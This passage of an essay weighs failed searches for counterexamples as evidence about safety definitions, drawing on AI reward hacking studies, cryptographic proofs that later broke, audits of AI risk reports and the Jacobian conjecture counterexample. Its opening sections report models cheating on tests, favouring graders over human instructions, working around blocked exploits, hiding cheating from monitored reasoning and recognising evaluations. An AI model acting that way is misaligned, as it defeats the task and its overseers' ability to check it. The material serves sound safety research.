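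Other comparisons suggest the opposite. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel, each from a written specification and a set of tests the agents could run. The researchers withheld other tests that combined the same features in realistic ways. A program that met the specification would pass both sets. All the models could pass nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. More capable models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, though every model scored lower on the hidden tests.

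The gap grew with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Giving agents more rounds of search didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole gap to reward hacking, which is too strong. A program whose parts don't work together will fail the hidden tests even if the agent tried its best, so weaker models may have larger gaps partly because they are worse programmers. But a program that passes the visible tests without doing the job is a counterexample to the tests' soundness, whether or not the agent cheated.

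Anthropic's tests also found less cheating in a more capable model. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of those tests, reports that on coding problems with no honest solution, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time and the stronger Claude Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time. When researchers told the models not to cheat, the rates fell to 37.5% and 20.0%. The newer model apparently paid more attention to what people said they wanted.

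Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reviews these and other studies and calls the evidence on capability mixed. Some of the disagreement is probably about what "capable" means. A better grasp of what people intend should reduce accidental misreadings, but training that rewards high scores can teach a model to pursue the score even when it understands that people want something else. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 favoured an automatic grader over conflicting human instructions, and did so more as training went on. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, however, reports that producing reward hacking by reinforcement learning was harder than expected, and that families of models differ a good deal in how readily they learn it.

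### What reduces it

Telling a model not to use a particular exploit helps a lot. In Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' tests, such instructions lowered the rate of cheating for every model except one whose rate was already low. In a simulated sales job, cheating almost disappeared. But the researchers knew which exploit to forbid because they had built the tasks around it, and they expect a smaller effect where nobody knows all the exploits. General requests can be much less effective. Rogero reproduces figures from METR's 2025 work in which cheating fell from 80% to 70% when the prompt said not to reward hack, but rose to 95% when it asked for methods the designer had probably intended.

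Giving models an honest alternative to cheating can also help. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let models skip a task whose instructions were missing, cheating on that task fell below 3% for every model but one, though the option to skip worked less well on coding problems. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most models cheated more as tasks got harder, and that instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating without ending it.

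Designers can also close the loopholes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts past incidents into eight recurring kinds of flaw and gives test designers a checklist. Rogero finds broad agreement that making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating, but agents sometimes look for another exploit. When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked one route to the answers, the agents tried to work around the block. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that models in training had been misusing an internal system for more than two months. The company learned of this only because the system crashed. It withdrew the models' access and repaired the flaws, but within days the models had found another way to use the same system, an example of the "nearest unblocked strategy" that Arbital had warned about.

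If developers penalize a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, it may keep cheating but stop mentioning it. METR therefore says it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. If the measured rate of cheating falls from 10% to 1%, the model could be cheating a tenth as often, or cheating as often as before but being detected a tenth as often.

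### From rough proxies to careful definitions

The researchers knew that all these objectives were rough. Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote flawed ones, a reward model only approximates people's preferences, and a few dozen tests don't fully define a database. So the experiments don't show how often a careful safety definition turns out to be unsound. They are more informative about $d$, because they show that weak search often finds nothing even when an objective is flawed. A reviewer who saw only the weak search would truthfully report that it found no counterexample.

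The low cheating rates of some capable models don't make the objectives any sounder. Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes in Gray Swan's scenarios in most of its runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra mostly left them alone. If researchers had tested the scenarios only with GPT-6.2 Astra, they might have concluded that there was little to exploit. An AI that respects people's intentions is safer to deploy, but it is a poor tool for finding flaws in a definition unless someone explicitly asks it to. The flaws will remain if someone later gives the definition to a different optimizer.

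How closely a definition resembles these proxies depends on how its author arrived at it. Gao and colleagues' proxies failed on answers unlike the examples they had learned from. A definition derived from an argument about every possible behaviour wasn't fitted to examples, so it may not fail on unfamiliar behaviour. A definition patched after each counterexample looks much more like a learned reward model, because its builder has fitted it to the counterexamples that reviewers happened to find.

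Testing such a definition with a strong optimizer is still worthwhile, because reviewers can examine the few behaviours that score highest, as METR did with o3, without having to imagine them first. But Pan and colleagues could see the true reward fall because they had a formula for it. With a safety definition, people have to judge each behaviour themselves, since anyone who had a reliable formula for what they wanted would use it as the definition.

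## Security definitions and audits that passed expert review

Cryptographers have written precise definitions of security for more than forty years, and other cryptographers specialize in breaking them. The history of these definitions shows how long a flaw can remain in work that experts have already read.

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide a security proof into four parts. The designers describe the protocol, meaning the exact series of messages that the parties exchange. They define the attacker's goal, computing power and ways of interacting with honest users. They state their assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard. Finally, they prove that a successful attacker would disprove one of the assumptions. The definition of the attacker serves as a safety definition, because a protocol counts as secure if no such attacker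 can succeed. Any of the four parts can fail. Koblitz and Menezes have been criticizing these proofs since 2004, so they collect failures, but they give dates and details for each one.

### A signature that two people can claim

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest proposed the standard definition of a secure digital signature in 1984. A signer has a secret key for making signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. The attacker may request signatures on any number of messages, and it wins if it then produces a valid signature on any other message. A signature scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

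The definition allows a signature to be valid under someone else's public key too. Koblitz and Menezes give the example of an online lottery in which players sign their chosen numbers. When Alice's number wins, she proves the ticket is hers by producing the public key that matches the signature. But if Bob can make a key that matches the same signature, he can claim the money first.

With RSA, a widely used signature scheme, small numbers are enough to show how Bob does it. A public key is a pair of numbers $(n, e)$, and each message is first boiled down to a number $h$. A signature $s$ is valid if $s^e$ leaves the remainder $h$ when divided by $n$. Suppose Alice's key is $(33, 3)$ and her lottery number gives $h = 5$. Her signature is 14. Bob, who doesn't know Alice's secret key, publishes the key $(187, 13)$, and both keys fit:

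$$14^3 \equiv 5 \pmod{33}, \qquad 14^{13} \equiv 5 \pmod{187}$$

Bob also has a working secret key, 37, which produces the signature 14 from the number 5. Real keys have hundreds of digits, but Bob can pick a value of $n$ for which the matching exponent is easy to work out. This method no longer works if everyone has to use the same exponent. More randomness in the choice of keys helps the attacker here, although cryptographers usually expect it to improve security.

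Bob hasn't signed a new message with Alice's key, so the scheme still meets the definition. When the definition was written in 1984, nobody had online lotteries in mind. People thought of digital signatures as better versions of handwritten ones, and nobody has a reason to claim someone else's handwritten signature. Researchers described the attack in 1999. In 2015, 16 years later, someone noticed that it worked on a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that browsers use to recognize websites. An attacker could have obtained a valid certificate for any site. The developers fixed the draft before anyone used it.

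Whether the definition is sound depends on what people use signatures for. It may be adequate for signing contracts but fail for lotteries. A reviewer in 1984 could have searched for years without finding this counterexample, because the use that makes it harmful didn't exist yet. Someone who writes a safety definition for a cleaning robot faces the same problem if other people later apply the definition to a robot that does a different job.

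Simple precautions would have helped. For example, the standard version of the attack would fail if signers had to include their public key in the message. But the definition doesn't require this, and designers who want a fast protocol have a reason to drop whatever it doesn't require. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk designed a faster variant of MQV, a protocol that lets two parties agree on a secret key. He left out a check on public keys that seemed unnecessary for his proof. The designers of MQV had included the check to stop a known attack, and some versions of Krawczyk's protocol turned out to be vulnerable to it. The proof also had errors, which Menezes described in 2007. Krawczyk was optimizing for speed subject to a formal definition, much like the robot that must finish quickly while obeying the 10 cm rule.

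### Definitions of a secret ballot

Problems with security definitions extend beyond signatures to electronic voting. In *SoK*, a 2015 survey, Bernhard, Cortier and colleagues examined the existing definitions of ballot privacy and found several shortcomings that nobody had noticed before. To their surprise, they concluded that none of the definitions was satisfactory. Each gave only weak guarantees, applied only to a limited class of voting schemes, or both.

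Fraser, Quaglia and Smyth (2019), in *A critique of game-based definitions of receipt-freeness for voting*, did the same for a related property. A voting scheme is receipt-free if voters can't prove to anyone how they voted, which makes it harder to buy votes. All three definitions they analysed were too strict in some way, and two were also too loose. A scheme could meet either of those two while revealing exactly how everyone voted, and such a scheme plainly isn't receipt-free.

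"Secret ballot" is a much clearer requirement than "no side effects". People have held secret ballots for well over a century and mostly agree on what counts as one. Yet specialists wrote definitions of ballot secrecy that allowed a public vote, and other specialists accepted them for publication.

Bernhard and colleagues proposed a replacement, but researchers have kept writing new definitions. *Fifty Shades of Ballot Privacy* (Cortier, Lallemand and Warinschi, 2020) describes a range of them for elections in which an attacker can tamper with the public list of ballots. *Protecting the Privacy of Voters* (Fraser and Quaglia, 2021) extends a definition for elections with honest officials to cover a dishonest ballot box. These newer definitions don't necessarily refute the earlier ones, because they deal with attackers that a definition for honest elections leaves out.

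### Three messages that stood for 17 years

The Needham-Schroeder protocol of 1978 is meant to let two people on a network confirm each other's identity. Once they have each other's public keys, it takes three messages. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob sends back Alice's number and a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice. Alice then returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob. Since only Alice could have read Bob's number, Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice.

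Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how an intruder, here called Mallory, can fool Bob:

1. Alice starts an ordinary session with Mallory and sends him her random number.
2. Mallory encrypts Alice's number and name for Bob and sends them on, so that Bob thinks Alice has contacted him.
3. Bob replies with both random numbers, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read this reply, but he forwards it to Alice.
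4. The reply looks just like the one Alice expects from Mallory. She decrypts it and sends Bob's number back to Mallory, encrypted for him.
5. Mallory passes the number on to Bob, who now believes that Mallory is Alice.

If Bob is a bank, Mallory can ask him to move £1,000 out of Alice's account. A small change fixes this by having Bob include his own name in his reply, so Alice can see that the reply didn't come from Mallory.

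Researchers had examined the protocol widely, according to *Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, a set of notes on protocol design. In 1981, three years after publication, Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco pointed out that it didn't guarantee that the public keys were current. Reviewers missed another flaw for 14 more years. *Description of the Needham Schroeder public key protocol and its attack* puts Lowe's discovery of that flaw 17 years after publication.

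The attack needs no mathematics and very little computing, but the intruder must be a legitimate user of the network, so that Alice is willing to start a session with him. A reviewer who considered only an outsider eavesdropping on Alice and Bob could check all three messages carefully and find nothing wrong. Even a short definition can therefore be hard to review if the reviewers have the wrong situation in mind.

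A year later, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe (1996) applied an automatic checker to the protocol. Such tools try the possible sequences of moves in a small model, including moves a person would dismiss as pointless, like forwarding a message without being able to read it. The model still has to include an intruder with an account.

### Proofs about a slightly different system

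In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a proof that one of Bluetooth's methods for pairing two devices was secure. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with an $x$ and a $y$ coordinate, and use them to compute a shared secret key. Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the two numbers match. The comparison is supposed to expose anyone who altered the messages in transit.

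In real devices, the six displayed digits depend only on the points' $x$ coordinates. Lindell's proof treated each point as indivisible, so the digits depended on the whole point. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. The attacker replaces each $y$ coordinate with zero and leaves the $x$ coordinates alone, so the displayed digits still match. If both devices choose even secret random numbers, which happens a quarter of the time, they end up with a shared key of zero, which the attacker also knows.

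The same thing happened repeatedly with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. In 2001 Krawczyk proved that TLS's way of combining encryption with authentication was secure, using a simplified model without the padding that fills out each message. In 2003 other researchers published an attack that used the padding. The attacker sends altered messages and learns whether the padding was correct from how they are rejected, for instance from how long the rejection takes. Version 1.1 of TLS, in 2006, removed most of this timing difference, and people thought the rest was too small to exploit. In 2011 another team proved version 1.1 secure, assuming that attackers can't tell why a message was rejected, and warned readers about that assumption. Two years later, an attack exploited the remaining timing difference.

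This is an example of the builder-breaker game in working software. Each repair stopped the previous attack, but each proof left out something that the next attack used. TLS 1.3 dropped the vulnerable encryption method in 2018.

OCB2, a method for encrypting and authenticating messages together, had a flawed security proof. Its designer published the method and proof in 2004, and OCB2 became part of an international standard in 2009. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, Inoue and Minematsu (2018) showed that an attacker could forge a message after seeing the encryption of one message whose contents were almost entirely known. One component of OCB2 is secure only when used under certain restrictions, which OCB2 didn't always follow. A reviewer who checked each part separately could have missed the problem.

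Inoue and Minematsu thought that OCB2 still kept messages private. The following year, Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) broke its privacy too, recovering whole messages in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*. Nobody had published a break of OCB2 for 14 years, but the second came a few months after the first, presumably because people now knew there was something to find.

| Case | What failed | Years until someone published the flaw | What the attack used |
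|---|---|---|---|
| Unforgeable signatures | The definition | 15 (1984 to 1999) | A second key that fits the same signature |
| Needham-Schroeder | The protocol | 17 (1978 to 1995) | An intruder who is also a legitimate user |
| TLS 1.0 encryption | The model behind the proof | 2 (2001 to 2003) | Padding that the proof left out |
| Bluetooth pairing | The model behind the proof | 9 (2009 to 2018) | A coordinate that the displayed number ignored |
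| OCB2 | The proof | 14 (2004 to 2018) | A component outside its permitted conditions |

Part of the explanation is that few people were looking. Koblitz and Menezes blame the way cryptographers publish. Conferences have strict deadlines, authors usually put their proofs in an appendix that reviewers needn't read, and careful reviewing earns no prestige. Submissions to the main online archive of cryptography papers also rose from fewer than four a week in 2002 to 24 a week in 2018. A published proof can also discourage people from looking for attacks, since attacking something already proved secure seems to have little point. With so little searching, the detection probability $d$ may be quite low even over 14 years without a published attack.

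Mridul Nandi, of the Indian Statistical Institute, and his coauthors found errors in the proofs of more than a dozen schemes. Only some of the proofs could be repaired, and one scheme, XLS, was found to be completely insecure seven years after publication. If one group can find that many errors in papers that had passed review, the reviews were much weaker evidence that the proofs were correct than they seemed.

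### Definitions that have held

One definition that has lasted is semantic security, which Goldwasser and Micali introduced in the early 1980s. It is meant to capture the idea that an encrypted message reveals nothing. Roughly, it requires that an eavesdropper can work out little more about a message from its encrypted form than from its length alone. An equivalent definition takes the form of a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives one of them encrypted, and guesses which it is. The encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power is right noticeably more than half the time.

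Cryptographers still build on this idea, and they have better reasons to trust it than the lack of a counterexample. One version is based on what an eavesdropper can learn and the other on a guessing game, yet provably the same encryption schemes satisfy both. Nobody designed the two versions to agree, so their agreement resembles the unexpected explanatory success that Dawid counts in favour of a physical theory.

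Semantic security has also lasted because it is narrow. Its original form covers only an attacker who listens. Cryptographers have added separate definitions for attackers who can obtain encryptions or decryptions of their choice, and these have had more problems. The usual definitions assume that an attacker submits each message whole. Antoine Joux and two colleagues noticed that an attacker with a smart card might submit a message block by block, choosing each block after seeing the previous one encrypted. A common encryption method that met the usual definition was insecure against this attack. In 2009 three other researchers found discrepancies between versions of a standard definition that cryptographers had thought was unambiguous.

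A proof can sometimes settle a worry about a definition. People use authentication codes, short tags attached to messages, to show that a message came from someone with the right key. The usual definition lets an attacker see tags for messages of its choice, but it leaves out that real attackers can also submit guesses and see whether the receiving device accepts them. Mihir Bellare and two coauthors proved that this extra ability doesn't help anyone forge a tag, so reviewers no longer have to worry about that class of attacks. But the proof covers only whether the device accepts a guess, and attackers can target some of these schemes by measuring how long the device takes to check one.

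Koblitz and Menezes (2011), in *Another Look at Security Definitions*, conclude that even logically elegant definitions fail to account for many kinds of attack. That seems right, but the definitions are still useful, because an engineer who knows that semantic security covers eavesdropping but not timing attacks can guard against timing attacks separately. The equivalent for a safety definition would be a statement of which harms, environments and optimizers it was written for. "No side effects" is hard to define partly because it has no such limits.

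### What a clean audit certifies

Most security reviews examine a particular product, not a definition. A clean audit report means that particular reviewers examined one version for a limited time and found nothing that the assumed kind of attacker could exploit. Readers can easily mistake this for the much stronger claim that the product is secure.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, make the assumed attacker explicit. Evaluators estimate the *attack potential* that an attack requires, based on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment involved. They certify that the product resists attackers up to a stated grade, from basic to high. If an attacker above that grade later gets in, the certificate may still have been correct.

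Reviewers of a safety definition could likewise state how much searching they did. "Five specialists found no counterexample in a month" gives readers useful evidence and lets them see that the review didn't cover a search through ten million behaviours. The review would also need to be repeated over time, since later AI models may search much harder. Even for searches within the stated limit, readers need to know how good the reviewers are at finding flaws, which the Pvote team could judge only after planting bugs.

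Companies sometimes skip the audit and offer a prize to anyone who can break their product. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier has long argued that surviving such a contest proves little. One reason is that the prize may not cover much of a specialist's time. If it is $10,000 and a skilled attacker sees a 5% chance of winning, entering is worth only $500. Nobody knows who tried, or for how long, and someone who does find a flaw may have a better use for it than claiming the prize. Suppose there is a 20% chance that anyone competent made a serious attempt, and that such a person would find an existing flaw half the time. Then the chance $d$ that the contest would expose the flaw is 0.1, and an unclaimed prize gives a Bayes factor of only 1.11 in favor of the product being secure. An unanswered invitation to refute a safety definition is weak evidence for the same reasons.

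AI companies have begun to let outsiders review their risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. One supporting argument is that Anthropic's own alignment assessment makes such misalignment unlikely, which is an inference from having searched for it and not found it.

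In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

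These two judgements are compatible. Suppose the methods would have raised an alarm in only 20% of the cases where the risk was high. A report with no alarm then favours low risk by a Bayes factor of only 1.25, which is weak evidence. METR agreed with the conclusion because of separate evidence about what the models could do. That evidence gets weaker as models improve, and the report would have to rely on methods that METR doubts.

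Jurkovic and colleagues also describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, though it removed nothing. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the danger that AI systems speed up AI research. METR had much better access this time and drew on extensive non-public data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR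 found most informative, which Anthropic removed to keep confidential information from other developers, so readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, but the audit's value to outside readers depends almost entirely on how much they trust METR.

### Broken systems get noticed

Someone could object that these examples were chosen because they failed. Researchers rarely publish a paper just to report that a protocol is still unbroken. If thousands of definitions and proofs are sound and a few dozen are not, listing only the failures makes the field look far worse than it is.

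The objection is correct about the share of proofs that are sound. Koblitz and Menezes list dozens of flawed ones, but without knowing how many proofs were equally prominent and correct, nobody can turn the list into a percentage. The voting surveys are less exposed to this problem because they began with the definitions in the literature and then looked for faults. (They aren't free of it. Researchers may choose to survey an area that already looks troubled, and Bernhard and colleagues had a definition of their own to propose.)

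The list is still useful for estimating $d$, because $d$ concerns only unsound cases. Koblitz and Menezes tabulate ten of the most notable proofs that turned out to be wrong, with publication dates for each proof and for the paper that exposed it. Seven of the ten had appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. The gaps between proof and exposure are 2, 2, 3, 3, 7, 8, 8, 8, 10 and 11 years.

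Other researchers had exposed only four of the ten after five years, and eight after eight years. If these proofs are typical, five years without a published error gives $d = 0.4$ and a Bayes factor of about 1.7, while eight years gives $d = 0.8$ and a factor of 5. Someone who started with even odds that a proof was correct would be 63% confident after five years and 83% after eight.

These figures are too generous to expert review because the table can include only flaws that someone has found, which leaves out those that take longest to find. If each flawed proof in the table had an equally prominent counterpart whose flaw nobody has noticed yet, reviewers would have caught only 8 of 20 within eight years, and the Bayes factor would fall from 5 to 1.7. Selection therefore biases the evidence in both directions, since failures are easier to notice than successes but the hardest flaws to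 notice are missing from the table.

The conclusions of flawed proofs often still hold, which is a better reply to the pessimist. Several of the errors that Nandi's group found could be fully repaired, and others reduced the promised security without eliminating it. Koblitz and Menezes still advise assuming the worst about an error until someone has shown which kind it is. This distinction mostly doesn't apply to a safety definition, because a counterexample refutes the definition itself rather than an argument for it.

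### Where the comparison breaks down

Software developers can usually repair a flaw after someone finds it. TLS protected web traffic for two decades while researchers broke it and engineers fixed it, and most users never noticed. But if people rely on a safety definition to control a very capable AI system, the first counterexample in use could cause irreversible damage. Cryptographers can tolerate learning after eight years that a proof was wrong, but someone deciding this month whether to deploy an AI system needs to know now what reviewers would find over those eight years.

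A break in cryptography is also much easier to recognize than a counterexample to a safety definition. A forged signature either passes verification or doesn't, and anyone with the public key can check. Inoue and Minematsu could confirm their attack by running it on OCB2's reference code. Safety researchers have no such test, and the judges in Drucker and Mahowald's experiments often couldn't agree even about everyday concepts. People will therefore reject some real counterexamples, which lowers $d$ further.

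Security auditors also work from established methods and known flaws. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can yet "audit" the risk of losing control of AI in this sense. Companies don't make standardized claims about risk that someone could cleanly check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. When a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to do well on that kind of test.

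Unlike a cryptographic protocol, an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that its models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it can pass any number of reviews, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem because it will recognize those too.

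## Mathematical statements tested by AI after long human search

Many mathematical conjectures have the same form as the claim that a safety definition is sound. Both are claims that something holds in every case, so a single counterexample refutes them. A conjecture also stays the same however people test it, whereas an AI system may behave well because it recognises a test. In 2026 AI systems settled several conjectures that had survived decades of human search, which gives some idea of how strong that survival was as evidence.

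### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that move points in space using polynomials, which are expressions built by adding and multiplying variables and numbers. In two dimensions, one such rule sends $(x, y)$ to $(x, y + x^2)$. Another polynomial rule, which sends $(x, y)$ to $(x, y - x^2)$, moves every point back. Some rules can't be reversed this way. For example, if a rule sends two different points to the same place, the result doesn't determine where a point started.

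The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches space near each point, and it is zero wherever the rule folds or crushes space. In the example it is 1 everywhere. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether every polynomial rule whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere has a polynomial reverse. The conjecture is that it does, which means in effect that a rule that never merges neighbouring points never merges distant ones either.

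On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who went on to release the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November, posted a counterexample in three dimensions. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, where he works. An extract from New Scientist on the website Human Progress gives its length as 216 characters. The rule turns $x$, $y$ and $z$ into three new numbers, written here with $u$ for $1 + xy$:

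$$F_1 = u^3 z + u(1+3u)\,y^2$$

$$F_2 = y + 3x\left(u^2 z + (1+3u)\,y^2\right)$$

$$F_3 = x\,(2 - 3xy - x^2z)$$

The map has Jacobian determinant −2 everywhere, but according to MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture*, it sends the points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ all to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$.

Anyone can check the three points by hand. At the second one, for example, $F_3$ is $2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$. The determinant takes longer but is routine algebra. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that the result had already been checked in Lean by the time he woke the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it in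 Isabelle, another language for computer-checked proofs. They also proved that the formulas they had entered for the determinant were built from the map's partial derivatives, which confirmed that the computer had checked the right quantity. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

### Why the counterexample works

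Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains the counterexample on his blog, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The explanation starts with the ways of splitting a cubic polynomial into a linear factor and a quadratic one. For instance, $(t-1)(t-2)(t-3)$ splits in three ways:

$$(t-1)(t^2-5t+6) = (t-2)(t^2-4t+3) = (t-3)(t^2-3t+2)$$

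Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs of factors to the same cubic, so it cannot be reversed overall. It can still be reversed near any one of these pairs, because a slight change to the cubic moves its roots 1, 2 and 3 only slightly, and it remains clear which root came from the linear factor. The conjecture rules out this combination.

These pairs don't yet form three-dimensional space. Doubling the linear factor and halving the quadratic one leaves the product unchanged, so Tao fixes the scale with an equation that also ensures that the linear factor's root differs from the quadratic's two roots. He then keeps only the cubics in which one particular coefficient is 1. The remaining pairs correspond one-to-one with the points of three-dimensional space, and polynomials give the conversion in both directions. Tao calls this step a miracle and doesn't have a fully satisfactory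 geometric explanation for it.

As two roots of the cubic approach each other, the equation that fixes the scale forces the factors' coefficients to grow without limit, so the corresponding points go off to infinity instead of merging. Shuhong Gao's *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) calls this "a loophole the Jacobian hypothesis never excluded". The determinant describes what happens near each point, so it doesn't rule out points going off to infinity. The step-by-step baseline that gave the robot no reason to close the front door had a similar gap.

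### Why nobody found it sooner

Trying rules one by one would have been hopeless. A polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has up to 120 coefficients, so a rule made of three such polynomials has up to 360. For the determinant to be constant, up to 1,329 of its coefficients must be zero. (Tao's post gives 1,299, but its formula works out to 1,329.) Allowing only −1, 0 and 1 as coefficients in the rule would still leave more than $10^{171}$ rules to try, and the search would miss Alpöge's rule, which has a coefficient of 12 when multiplied out.

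But a person can derive essentially the same rule with a few pages of algebra, as van den Essen (2026) showed two months later in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. If a polynomial rule has a polynomial reverse, none of its outputs can be a product of two simpler polynomials. Any rule with a constant determinant and an output that factorizes is therefore a counterexample. The simplest output to try in two dimensions is $x + x^2y$, which equals $x(1 + xy)$, but a theorem from 1955 rules it out. Van den Essen added a term with the third variable, $x^3z$, and assumed that the other two outputs contained $z$ only to the first power. He took the simplest option whenever the equations left a choice, and after a few such choices they had a solution.

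Van den Essen has worked on the conjecture since 1985, but he found this route only after seeing the answer. One of his former students pointed out that Alpöge's third output also factorizes. Even then, van den Essen at first thought it too much to hope that $x + x^2y$ itself could be an output of a counterexample in three dimensions, though it can. The algebra was within reach for decades, but people had no reason to try those particular polynomials in three dimensions and expect them to work.

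Gao reports that before 2026, Stuart Wang had proved the conjecture for polynomials of degree 2 in any number of dimensions, and Tzuong-Tsieng Moh had verified it up to degree 100 in two dimensions. By 2022 others had raised the lower limit for a two-dimensional counterexample to degree 108, according to MathWorld. Alpöge's rule has degree 7 but is in three dimensions, so none of these results covered it. Testing a safety definition exhaustively in a small simulated room gives the same sort of evidence, because the definition may still fail when a door is added.

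The standard tools may have made a simple counterexample harder to find. Mathematicians had proved that they could settle the conjecture by settling it, in all dimensions, for rules of a special form in which each output is one variable plus some cubic terms. The simpler polynomials help with a proof, but they can hinder a search for counterexamples. Converting to this form lowers the degree by adding variables, so a compact counterexample in three dimensions becomes a much larger one in many dimensions. *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, a forum post by a self-described non-mathematician, offers prompts meant to lead Fable 5 to the counterexample again. Its main hints include avoiding these special forms and looking in three dimensions. The post is weak evidence about how Alpöge found the counterexample, but it illustrates how people who rely on the same useful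 tool could overlook the same possibilities.

Many people were also trying to prove the conjecture rather than disprove it. At least five incorrect proofs were published, according to MathWorld. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026) that Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, both famous in their day, claimed proofs. In 2004 Carolyn Dean of the University of Michigan announced a proof for two dimensions. Mel Hochster, an expert in the field, spent about a hundred hours checking every detail and declared it correct. It had a flaw, and according to Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*, Dean was soon trying to repair it.

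Trying to prove a statement is a poor substitute for looking for a counterexample, though a gap in the proof that is hard to close can show where to look. *Guessing the Truth*, a blog post by the computer scientist Richard Lipton, describes how Erik Zeeman spent almost ten years trying to prove his own conjecture about knots. One day he tried to disprove it instead, and succeeded within hours. So 87 years without a counterexample is much weaker evidence than 87 years spent looking for one would be. The lack of counterexamples to a safety definition is likewise weaker evidence if its reviewers mostly tried to prove theorems about it.

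### What mathematicians had believed

The long failed search for a counterexample did not mislead everybody. In 2004 the mathematical physicist Peter Woit wrote in *Proof of the Jacobian Conjecture* that for more than two variables "many people believe it is not even true". Harvard's mathematics course page *Keller Jacobian Conjecture* quotes a 2015 book as saying that most people believed the two-dimensional case and suspected that the conjecture was false in higher dimensions.

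They had reasons for the suspicion. Sergey Pinchuk had constructed a polynomial rule for the real plane that merges points even though its determinant is never zero. His example showed that a rule can merge distant points without folding space anywhere, though it didn't refute Keller's conjecture because its determinant isn't constant. *Polynomial Automorphisms and the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 1997) discusses then-recent counterexamples to another related conjecture, the Markus-Yamabe conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that if a system's equations look stable near every point, the whole system settles into its resting state. It is true in two dimensions and false in all higher ones.

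These mathematicians gave the failed search about the right weight. They had seen similar claims fail, and they didn't let the lack of a counterexample outweigh that. A reviewer can treat a new safety definition the same way by asking whether the definitions it most resembles turned out to be sound.

How long a claim has survived is a poor guide on its own. Littlewood and Strigini's formula estimates the chance that a program will keep running without failure, given how long it has already done so. Someone who started with practically no opinion and applied the formula to the Jacobian conjecture in mid-2025 would have given it about a 99% chance of lasting another year. The formula assumes that testing continues under the same conditions. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Alpöge posted the counterexample 40 days later.

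### The unit distance conjecture

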